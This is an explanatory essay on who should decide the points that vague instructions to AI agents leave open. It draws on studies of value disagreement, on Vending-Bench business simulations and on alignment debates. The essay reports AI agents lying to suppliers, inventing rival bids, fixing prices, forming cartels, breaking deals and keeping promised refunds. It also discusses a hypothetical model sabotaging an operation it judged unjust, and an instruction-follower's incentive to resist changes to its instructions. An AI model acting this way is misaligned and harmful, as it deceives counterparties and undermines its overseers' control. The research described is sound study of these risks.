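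Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. Disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever of the two values divided the models more. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, the result when six models score 2 and the other six score 5.

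At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000. The requests were designed to force hard choices, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary use. Claude 4 Opus graded all the answers, including its own.

The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the company's published spec. Three judge models read the whole spec and voted on whether each answer complied. The table gives results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

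| Requests | All five models complied (%) | None complied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1 | 1.1 |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3 | 3.6 |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9 | 5.1 |

Zhang and colleagues focus on requests where none of the models' answers complied with the spec, because these often reveal principles that contradict each other. The requests where every answer complied are closer to the founder's situation. In nearly a fifth of the cases where OpenAI's own models clearly disagreed, the judges accepted all five answers. When one user wanted to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing. The spec permitted both responses, so the help the user got depended on which model answered.

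The judges agreed with each other on only 67.5 to 76.8 percent of the answers, depending on the pair. This is consistent with the disagreement He and colleagues found when models applied written rules.

For most values, models from the same developer had similar leanings. Ethical responsibility tended to come first for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini, and efficiency for Grok and OpenAI's models. The pattern was more mixed for "business effectiveness", so the founder couldn't tell from the developer's name alone how a model would run her company.

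### Where models sound alike

Different models often give very similar answers to requests that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) chose 100 of these requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or describing a phone case. They sampled 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25 of the models. They compared two answers by converting each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring the vectors' *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

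Answers from a single model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, and the averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. By comparison, randomly paired answers typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models from the Chinese developer Qwen produced the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that models may share training data or may have learned from text that other models wrote.

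In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that random pairs are too low a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61.2 percent of pairs above 0.8 with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The remaining effect is much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

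Counting ideas avoids some of these difficulties. Jiang and colleagues had asked models for a metaphor involving time. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled 2,150 of the answers, from 43 models, and found that 90.2 percent compared time to a river. In their own sample from 15 newer models, the figure was 80.5 percent. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, though, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Without a sample of human answers, nobody can tell whether the models' answers vary less than people's.

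### The same first idea, different priorities

These results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Two memos about pricing in poor countries could share a topic, a format and most of their vocabulary, even if one recommends a discount and the other full price. Their cosine similarity might be high, but they would be far apart on the scale from 0 to 6. The studies also used different kinds of requests. A request for a metaphor lets every model use the most familiar idea, whereas Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs to make familiar ideas conflict.

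If the founder asked several models to grow her company, they might all start with the same advertising campaign but differ on whether to raise prices for customers who can't easily leave. If she switched providers, she might get the same campaign with a different approach to her customers, and she might not notice the similarity or the difference.

One founder who accepts the plan a model usually recommends has little effect on anyone else. But suppose 1,000 health foundations each have money for one sickle-cell programme. If their own staff decided, 550 might choose specialist hospitals and 450 newborn care. If they all followed a model that recommended hospitals 95 percent of the time, only about 50 would fund newborn care. Each foundation's plan would be permitted and defensible, yet children in rural Nigeria would lose most of the help they might have received. Using a second model would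 improve this only if it tended to recommend different plans.

Even a small leaning can have large effects at this scale. No single founder would notice a shift of two percentage points towards one supplier, but across a million companies it would move 20,000 contracts. Some plans also fail when everyone adopts them. One café can do well by opening at five in the morning, but ten on the same street probably can't. But a developer can measure and correct one model's leaning more easily than the habits of a million managers, although people disagree about whether developers should be the ones to do it.

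### A simulated company

The closest test of "grow this company" so far is Vending-Bench 2, built by the AI safety company Andon Labs, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year. It chooses stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and answers customers. According to TechFeed, a single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and only the final bank balance counts. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that some suppliers are adversarial and that each model's score is an average over five runs. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents work at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

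In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". The model also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the Arena, where it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices.

In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. The difference could be due to chance, since two models with the same tendency would show a gap this large about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that rewards during training might explain Fable 5's behaviour, but this is also conjecture.

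A month earlier, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* had reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models, and had given up their other deceptive tactics, such as lying about having paid refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported that in April, under the same rules, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without such tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. So an honest plan could win, and the two models still behaved differently.

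Several press reports describe a July Arena round, part of Andon Labs' newest findings. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. (Opus 5's much-quoted average of $11,182 comes from running the business without competitors.) The agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). Over the simulated year, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). Opus 5 also invented bids from other suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), and TechFeed mentions refund complaints that went unanswered.

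### Open choices and broken rules

Much of this behaviour was prohibited, so it doesn't show how models choose among permitted plans. Opus 4.6 gave examples of both prohibited and permitted behaviour in February. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". Futurism reports that it also sold chocolate bars at a high markup to rivals who were desperate for stock. The table classifies several cases by rules that apply in most countries.

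| What an agent did | Lawful choice or breach? |
|---|---|
| Moved into wholesaling without any request to do so | Lawful choice |
| Charged rivals a high markup | Usually a lawful choice, though a harsh one |
| Sold at $2.14 after agreeing to a $2.15 minimum | The price was lawful, but the agreement was not |
| Planned to make a rival dependent on its supplies | Depends partly on its power in the market |
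| Fixed prices with rivals | Breach of competition law |
| Invented a rival supplier's offer | Deception, and possibly fraud |
| Promised a refund and kept the money | Probably a breach of consumer law |

The lawful choices matter most for an instruction like the founder's, because no compliance check would stop them. She might be pleased that the system had moved her company into wholesale, or she might have spent years avoiding that business. Journalists have written much less about such decisions than about cartels, so people outside Andon Labs can't easily tell how consistently each model makes them.

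TechRepublic cautions that a simulation doesn't prove a model would behave the same way in a live business. An agent that treats the simulation as a game might lie to suppliers the way a poker player bluffs.

### Real shops

Andon Labs has also let agents run real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its prompt included the line "Your task is to generate profits from it" and an instruction to stock popular products from wholesalers. Unlike "grow this company", this prompt specified what kind of growth to pursue. The shop lost money, partly because customers could talk the agent into discounts, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026).

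By August 2025, agents were running seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs' staff to refill the machines. According to dataqbs (2026), the company has since opened Andon Market, an AI-run physical store.

The clearest example of a lawful choice in these trials is one made by an agent called Mona. According to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence, Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and ran one event at a loss to gain exposure. Human managers might disagree about whether that was a waste of money. An instruction to make a profit leaves open how long the owner is willing to wait for it.

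These trials show what individual agents did, but they don't compare several models in the same shop under the same conditions. The agents' power is also modest. Their mistakes might leave a store overstocked with soft drinks, for example. No published experiment has yet tested an agent with a goal that takes months to achieve and real power over a firm's staff, debts and ownership.

### Would one sentence remove these leanings?

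If a model's leanings were weak, the founder could correct them by adding a sentence to her prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with metaphors, using 12 topics and 15 models. Their five rewordings included asking for something creative, telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and telling it to work out what most models would write and then do something else.

Every rewording increased the measured variety of the answers. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers the researchers could classify. But the *effective number of ideas* (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled, so even these figures are uncertain. The rewordings also increased variety within each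 model's answers more reliably than they increased differences between models. A founder who adds "be original" may therefore get a less predictable plan that still resembles the one her competitor gets from another model.

The conflicts that Zhang and colleagues studied also provide indirect evidence. At most 150,000 of their requests were neutral, because each pair of values produced only one neutral version. So the user was already leaning towards one side in at least 70,000 of the 220,000 requests where two models clearly disagreed. That leaning didn't bring the models into agreement, although some of those users wanted things that a model might reasonably resist.

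Direct instructions about conduct probably work better than hints. Shayegani and colleagues reminded their agents to reflect, which reduced blind goal-directedness but didn't eliminate it. Project Vend doesn't show how much instructions help in a real shop. Its second phase went better, but the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, and IntuitionLabs notes that nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them.

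To write a specific sentence, the founder also has to know which tendency to correct. After reading about Fable 5, she could add "don't fix prices" and "don't lie to suppliers", but she probably wouldn't think to add "don't become a wholesaler" or "don't run events at a loss" until the agent had done one of those things.

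## Who should decide what the words leave open?

The founder can't correct a leaning she doesn't know her system has, so the system will settle many open points according to that leaning unless somebody arranges a better way. One proposal is that the principal should decide everything important and the system should only serve her. Another is that the system should use judgement its developers have trained into it. A third is that the people a choice affects should have a say, directly or through a public procedure.

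### The principal decides

Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, wants the first AGI systems (AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) to have the central aim of doing what their principal tells them. The system should work out what the principal means, rather than obey literally, and check before doing anything important, as a good employee would. A good employee told to sell more of one product won't take customers away from the firm's other product, because the boss might not want that. A good employee told to open a European division brings the boss several plans before committing to one, since each plan opens some opportunities and closes others.

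Herd's system learns only what people tend to mean by what they say, whereas the machine in an assistance game tries to find out what a person wants and then provides it. An employee who feels sure that the boss secretly wants a holiday still doesn't arrange a month's cover without asking, because most people would resent someone else making that decision for them, even if the guess was right.

The main attraction of this approach is that people can correct mistakes as they go. If the founder's system moves into wholesaling and she hates it, she can tell it to stop. Nobody has to write down what humanity should want for the far future, which nobody knows how to do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly argues that safe instruction-following has much more "error tolerance" than building a system whose long-term goals we would be happy to see it pursue extremely hard.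 The founder can also run her company by her own values. She can choose a small, eccentric firm over a large, sensible one, even if the system's developer has a different idea of a good company.

An obedient system might also be easier to monitor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill observes that if developers give a system no aims of its own, any sign of scheming is a clear warning. If they have trained it to care about society, they may not be able to tell whether it is misbehaving or acting on the concern they gave it. But he isn't sure that obedient systems are safer. Models learn from text by people who have goals, so a model given no goals of its own might pick some up unpredictably. A model that obeys any order might also come to resemble the sort of person who would do so. MacAskill thinks only experiments can settle this.

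"Serving the principal" can mean several things. Gabriel distinguishes systems that follow someone's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences or interests. The founder's instruction was to grow the company, and she intends to stay in charge of it. Her past choices might show that she always takes the quickest money, although on reflection she would prefer not to, and working less might be in her interest. Herd chooses instructions, interpreted as the principal meant them, but a system could claim to serve the founder by following any of the five.

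### Too many choices, and too many people

A principal can't review every choice a system makes. Suppose the founder's system makes 5,000 choices a week that somebody might care about, and she needs two minutes to consider each. Reviewing them all would take 167 of the week's 168 hours. She will look at a small fraction, and the system's tendencies will determine most of the rest, even if everyone describes the system as a servant.

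Herd answers that a good employee doesn't ask about everything either. The founder can give standing instructions that cover many choices, ask the system how it would interpret various orders, and tell it to review its plans before any major step. This greatly reduces the number of questions, but the system still has to judge which steps are major.

The system also has to accept correction. In a later essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd points out that a system trained only to complete its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction, because a change would prevent it from finishing. The proposed remedy is to give the system three standing orders, in order of priority: shut down if told to, stay open to new instructions, and carry out the latest one. Herd admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack", though current models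 already handle ranked goals fairly well.

A reader of the later essay objects that following instructions does nothing to resolve conflicts between principals, and that refusing a fixed list of bad requests won't prevent all the subtler harms to other people. To handle those, the reader argues, the system would need values so that it could weigh the consequences for others. Herd partly agrees. Both essays accept that obedient AI leaves power with people who may be foolish or malicious, and Herd hopes that developers will use instruction-following systems to help work out how to give later ones good values. Until then, the system would carry out a founder's harsh instructions if they were lawful.

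### The system uses its own judgement

*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) defines an AI's character as the stable dispositions that shape how it handles ethically significant choices, ambiguity and conflicting considerations. These dispositions can come from the prompt and the surrounding software as well as from the model. Under this definition, a system that rigidly follows rules also has a character, so developers can't avoid the question by building a system without one.

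They argue that instructions constrain a system's behaviour without determining it, because people often hand over a task before they know exactly what they want. Someone who asks an AI whom to vote for may have weak opinions about both the candidates and how to choose between them, so she would be happy with many kinds of response. One system might compare the parties' policies, while another might ask what matters most to her. Each conversation has a small effect, but there could be hundreds of millions of them.

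An AI's character matters most when nobody foresaw the situation. MacAskill and Davidson imagine an AI that manages logistics for a multinational company and notices suspicious orders of DNA samples and laboratory equipment, all going to one address. The buyer is a member of a doomsday cult who wants to make a biological weapon. A system trained only to do its job does nothing, while one trained to be a good citizen contacts the authorities. The AI's principal never mentioned suspicious orders, and the buyer might make the weapon before anyone thinks to ask about them.

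The two claim only that the choice between an ethical and an obedient system matters a great deal, not that a system should be ethical. MacAskill goes further in the interview, saying he would like systems to have some concern for society and perhaps a very broad, uncontroversial idea of a good outcome. They could then nudge people in directions those people would endorse on reflection, or towards something that clearly benefits society when the user hardly cares. For example, if two trucking firms offer the founder the same price and reliability, but one makes its drivers work dangerous hours, the system could choose the other. He doesn't want an AI to announce that a particular moral theory is true.

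### Does character make a difference?

MacAskill and Davidson set out the main argument against their own view. Companies need profit, satisfied users and public approval, and governments want military power, so competition may force all developers to give their AI much the same character. Or developers may let customers choose whatever character they like. Either way, the developer's own preferences wouldn't matter much.

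The next part of the argument is that people direct what AI systems do. Many tasks have a correct answer that someone can check, so the system's character can make little difference. A user who is determined to do something can ignore the system's advice, divide the job into innocent-looking parts, rewrite the prompt or retrain the model. Even people who see only a tiny fraction of what their systems do can set the general direction, as chief executives do in large companies. An AI might suggest that its developer spend more computing power on safety research, but people would still decide, and the suggestion probably wouldn't change their decision much.

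They accept that these pressures considerably narrow the range of possible characters, but reply that it is still wide. Companies with very different cultures succeed. There may be only a few leading AI developers, or even one, and AI may advance too quickly for the market to eliminate differences that barely affect profit. Competition also has little influence on how models behave in rare events. Constitutional crises are so uncommon that no developer will lose customers over how its model behaves in one, but that behaviour could affect a whole country.

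Their remaining replies are about timing. The public doesn't yet have firm expectations about AI. People who get used to systems with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with anything legal, while people who get used to systems that simply do as they're told may resent any hesitation. Companies would build for whichever expectation took hold, so early choices could last. Powerful people will also make demands about how AI behaves once it can threaten them, and MacAskill and Davidson would rather settle those demands in advance than in a crisis.

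They rely on historical cases and invented scenarios rather than measurements. But experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Andon Labs support them on one point, by showing that competing developers' current models make different choices in the same situation. It is harder to show that these differences will last. Even if they do, that would show only that character can fill the gaps in an instruction, not that it should.

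### Whose character?

The main objection is that this approach moves influence from millions of principals to the few people who train the models. MacAskill raises this himself in the interview, saying that society may hand over more and more decisions to systems with a lot of discretion, that "a handful of AI companies" now decide what those systems are like, and that only a few people within each company have primary responsibility for it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that many people find it creepy for a system to weigh their request against an agenda of improving them, and would like it even less if people with very different beliefs had written the agenda.

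One reply is that obedience doesn't remove this influence, because training gives an obedient model leanings too. Developers who choose a model's character deliberately can at least publish it so that outsiders can criticise it.

Another reply is to limit the character to values that nearly everyone shares. This would exclude cruelty, lying and indifference to a stranger's safety. It helps less with the foundation's choice between gene therapy and basic care, because people who share those values can still disagree about it.

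MacAskill and Davidson describe a model of exemplary character that works throughout the military, reasonably concludes that an operation is unjust, and sabotages it. The president accuses the developer of building an ideological weapon, and the military switches to a competitor's purely obedient model. In the version they prefer, the model also follows clear rules about when it will help the military, and it assists with the operation. Both political parties helped to write those rules, and the public had a chance to test them. In this version, much of the authority has moved from the model's judgement to the process that produced the rules.

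MacAskill and Davidson credit Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's model spec with drawing attention to the choice between obedient and ethical AI. OpenAI's spec ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Under the spec, models should interpret instructions according to their likely purpose, and businesses and users can change many of the defaults. Anthropic relies more on trained judgement. Its constitution contains a short list of absolute bans. Otherwise, Anthropic asks Claude to be helpful, to respect people's right to make their own decisions, and to care about others its actions affect. For now, it also asks Claude to put human oversight of AI ahead of its own ethical views. Neither document settles whether the founder's system should sell her shares.

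### Those affected decide

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, reject both the idea that AI should follow human intentions and the idea that it should simply be helpful, honest and harmless. They think neither standard gives enough guidance to systems that work in many fields and affect many parties. They also think both have the wrong kind of justification. People affected by a system are owed reasons for how it operates, even though they disagree about what is valuable. The founder's consent, for example, is a good reason for using her money, but it doesn't give the people who live beside her factory a reason to accept lorries at three in the morning.

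Gabriel and Keeling would therefore align AI with principles that come from a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a similar view of the competing claims of users, developers and society, and allows the principles to vary with local customs and the kind of work. It mentions efforts to draw up principles with representative samples of the public, or with the communities that a technology affects most.

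The foundation's choice shows why this view is attractive. A patient in Boston and a two-year-old in rural Nigeria both have a great deal at stake, but neither gives the system its instructions. If the system served only the foundation, it would consider them only as far as the foundation did. A system with good character would consider them, but neither would have a say in how it weighed their claims.

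MacAskill and Davidson suggest a more political version, which they call *compromise alignment*. Developers would work out what a broad coalition of those with "hard power" could accept, get their agreement in advance, and let them verify that the systems behave as promised. In one scenario, a country that has fallen behind in AI fears that its rival's systems will help to depose its government. If both countries have negotiated rules for those systems and verified that the systems follow them, the weaker country has less reason to attack its rival's data centres. This could prevent a war, but a coalition of the powerful doesn't include everyone affected. The child in Nigeria has no hard power, and an agreement that every major government accepted might do nothing for her.

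Public procedures are also slow. Suppose the foundation's programme would save 1,000 children a year until a fixed date ten years from now. If a year of consultation delayed the start, the programme would save 1,000 fewer children. To make up for this, the consultation would have to improve the programme enough to save about 1,111 children in each of the nine remaining years, an increase of 11 percent. That might be realistic if the consultation led the foundation to choose a much better plan, but not if it only changed which clinics came first.

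The public can settle principles once, in advance, instead of debating every plan, just as a building code sets rules for staircases so that builders don't need a public meeting before each one. But general principles also leave points open. The principles that Buyl and colleagues used came from an exercise in public participation, and they still conflicted in many cases.

People also have good reason to want to make some choices themselves. If the founder wants to keep her company small, hire her cousin or close on Fridays, it isn't obvious why a citizens' panel should be able to tell her AI system to do otherwise. A defender of public procedures can answer that a fair procedure would protect such private choices, as most constitutions do. The dispute would then be about which choices count as private, and a large employer's hiring policy is a harder case than a family's choice of holiday.

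### How tightly should a principal limit the system?

A principal can combine the first two approaches by setting limits and letting the system choose within them. The economist Bengt Holmström introduced a precise model of this arrangement in 1977, and Ball and Gao (2023) describe the standard version in *Benefiting from Bias*.

Suppose the founder's system chooses the share of nights on which the factory runs a late shift. The best share for her, θ, depends on demand. She knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, while the system can forecast θ exactly. If the system chooses y, her loss is (y − θ)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The system is biased towards growth and prefers θ + b, where b is the strength of this bias. She can forbid any choices she likes, but can't pay or fine the system.

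If she gives the system full freedom, it always overshoots by b, so she loses b². If she fixes one share in advance, the best choice is a half, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833. Holmström showed that the best rule in this setting is a cap, which lets the system choose any share up to some limit c.

To find c, note that the cap makes a difference only when the system wants more than c, which happens when θ is above c − b. In those cases the system chooses c, so c should equal the average value of θ between c − b and 1:

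c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b

When θ is below 1 − 2b, the system still overshoots by b. Above that point it chooses the cap, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The average loss is b² − 4b³/3, as long as b is less than a half.

| Leaning (b) | Best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with the cap | Loss with one fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
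| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |

Limits help more when the system's leaning is stronger, but delegation is then worth less. When the leaning is slight, the cap removes only 13 percent of the loss from giving the system full freedom, and she could do without it. When the leaning is strong, the cap removes 53 percent of that loss, but the system reaches the cap four times in five, and the arrangement is only about 10 percent better than fixing the share herself.

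Caps aren't always the best limit. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study a more general version and find that allowing one continuous range of choices is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Ball and Gao find that when the agent has to make an effort to learn θ, the principal may do better by also forbidding choices near the one the agent would make without any research, because this makes guessing less attractive.

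### When a better forecaster is worse

Anesi and Seidmann (2011) conclude in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that, for some intermediate leanings, the principal prefers a less well-informed agent to an expert with the same leaning.

In the founder's factory, let b be 0.2. An expert system with the best cap gives her an average loss of 0.0293. Suppose instead that a cruder system can detect only whether θ is above or below a half, and she lets it choose either 25 or 75 percent of nights. When θ is below a half, θ averages 0.25, so the system's target is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, which is closer to 25 percent than to 75. The system therefore makes the choice she would want, and her average loss falls to 0.0208.

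The same two options would work badly with the expert, because it would choose 75 percent whenever θ was above 0.3, and her loss would rise to 0.0408. The crude system has too little information to exploit those cases. So if the leaning stays the same, greater capability can make delegation worse for the principal. That isn't a general reason to prefer weaker AI, because a forecaster with no information would be no better than a fixed share.

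### What the model leaves out

To set the right cap, the founder has to know the direction and strength of the leaning. If she sets the cap at 0.9 because she believes b is 0.1, but it is actually 0.4, she loses 0.1017, which is more than she would lose with a fixed share. If she makes the opposite mistake and sets the cap at 0.6, she loses 0.0267, about three times as much as necessary. Few principals have measurements of their system's leanings on matters like late shifts.

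The model also assumes that there is a right answer for her and that the system can observe it. If she hasn't decided how much she values growth against quiet evenings, θ has no value to forecast. In the model, she can't ask the system questions or hear its reasons, and the system never breaks the limit. The model also can't represent a choice that closes off later ones.

Nobody else appears in the model either, but they are easy to add. Suppose each extra unit of night work costs the neighbours h, measured in the same units as her loss. If a town council wanted to minimise the combined loss, it would set the cap at

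c = 1 − b − h

With b at 0.1 and h at 0.2, the cap falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Even if the system had no leaning of its own, the council would still want a cap of 0.8, because it would do exactly what the founder wanted, and she doesn't bear the neighbours' losses. The case for letting the principal decide is therefore much stronger when the results mainly affect her.

### Different open points, different deciders

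All three approaches lead to the same result for many choices. None would require a public hearing on the typeface of the founder's brochure, or let her system sell the company while she can't be reached. They differ most when a choice harms other people without breaking a law, when nobody can undo it, or when the principal has no view yet.

If the founder has a view and the choice affects only her, the system should follow it or ask her. If she has no view and the choice is easy to undo, the system can try something and show her the result. If the choice can't be undone, the system has a strong reason to wait for her. This holds even for a hard choice of the kind Chang describes, where no amount of thought reveals a better option. The founder should decide because she has to live with the outcome, even if she knows no more than the system does.

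Her view carries less weight when other people would be harmed. Suppose she wants to dismiss ten people whose jobs the system could do, and the law allows it. A purely obedient system would prepare the dismissal letters. One with MacAskill's broad concern for society might first show her a plan to retrain them, then do as she asked. Under Gabriel and Keeling's approach, what the system should do would depend on whether a fair process had produced principles for such dismissals.

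The table suggests a decider for several open points in the two examples. Some of these are disputable.

| Open point | Who bears the result? | Easy to undo? | Who might decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The founder's company* | | | |
| Which of two equally good suppliers to use | Mainly the suppliers | Yes | The system |
| Whether to move into wholesaling | Mainly the founder | Partly | The founder, before the system signs contracts |
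| Whether to sell control to the fund | The founder and her staff | No | The founder, after time to think |
| How often to run a late shift | Staff and neighbours | Yes | The system, within limits from the founder, her staff and the town |
| Whether to use news about customers' families | Customers | No | Customers, under a public rule |
| *The sickle-cell programme* | | | |
| When to schedule clinic appointments | Patients | Yes | The system, with patients able to change them |
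| Whether a patient has gene therapy | The patient | No | The patient, with a doctor's advice |
| Whether to choose an embryo without the disease | The couple and their future child | No | The couple, within the law |
| Whether to fund hospitals or newborn care | Patients in several countries | Partly | The foundation, after hearing from patients and health ministries |

The last row is the hardest. The money belongs to the foundation, and many people think that donors may choose their own causes. But the foundation probably knows less than a Nigerian health ministry about what will still work in five years, and the families will live with its decision. Letting the ministry and the families advise would take account of this while leaving the decision to the foundation. Some people would say that advice is too little, and their case becomes stronger if many foundations rely on models that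 recommend the same plan.

The division also allows partial answers. The foundation could start buying antibiotics and vaccines for children already diagnosed, which few people would oppose, while it consulted patients and ministries about the rest of the budget. That would avoid most of the harm from delay.

Somebody still has to sort each open point into the right row, and the system will usually do this first because it finds them first. Suppose it signs a distribution contract that gives the distributor the right to match any future offer for the company. If the system treats this as a routine purchase, the founder will never see the clause, although it affects who may later own her company. A default, such as sending her any contract that lasts more than a year, can catch some of these mistakes.

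She could also check a random sample. If the system has wrongly treated 2 percent of its choices as routine, a sample of 200 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one such mistake. Checking the sample would take her less than seven hours at two minutes per choice. But she would find the mistake only after the system had acted, so sampling is a better safeguard for packaging orders than for share sales.
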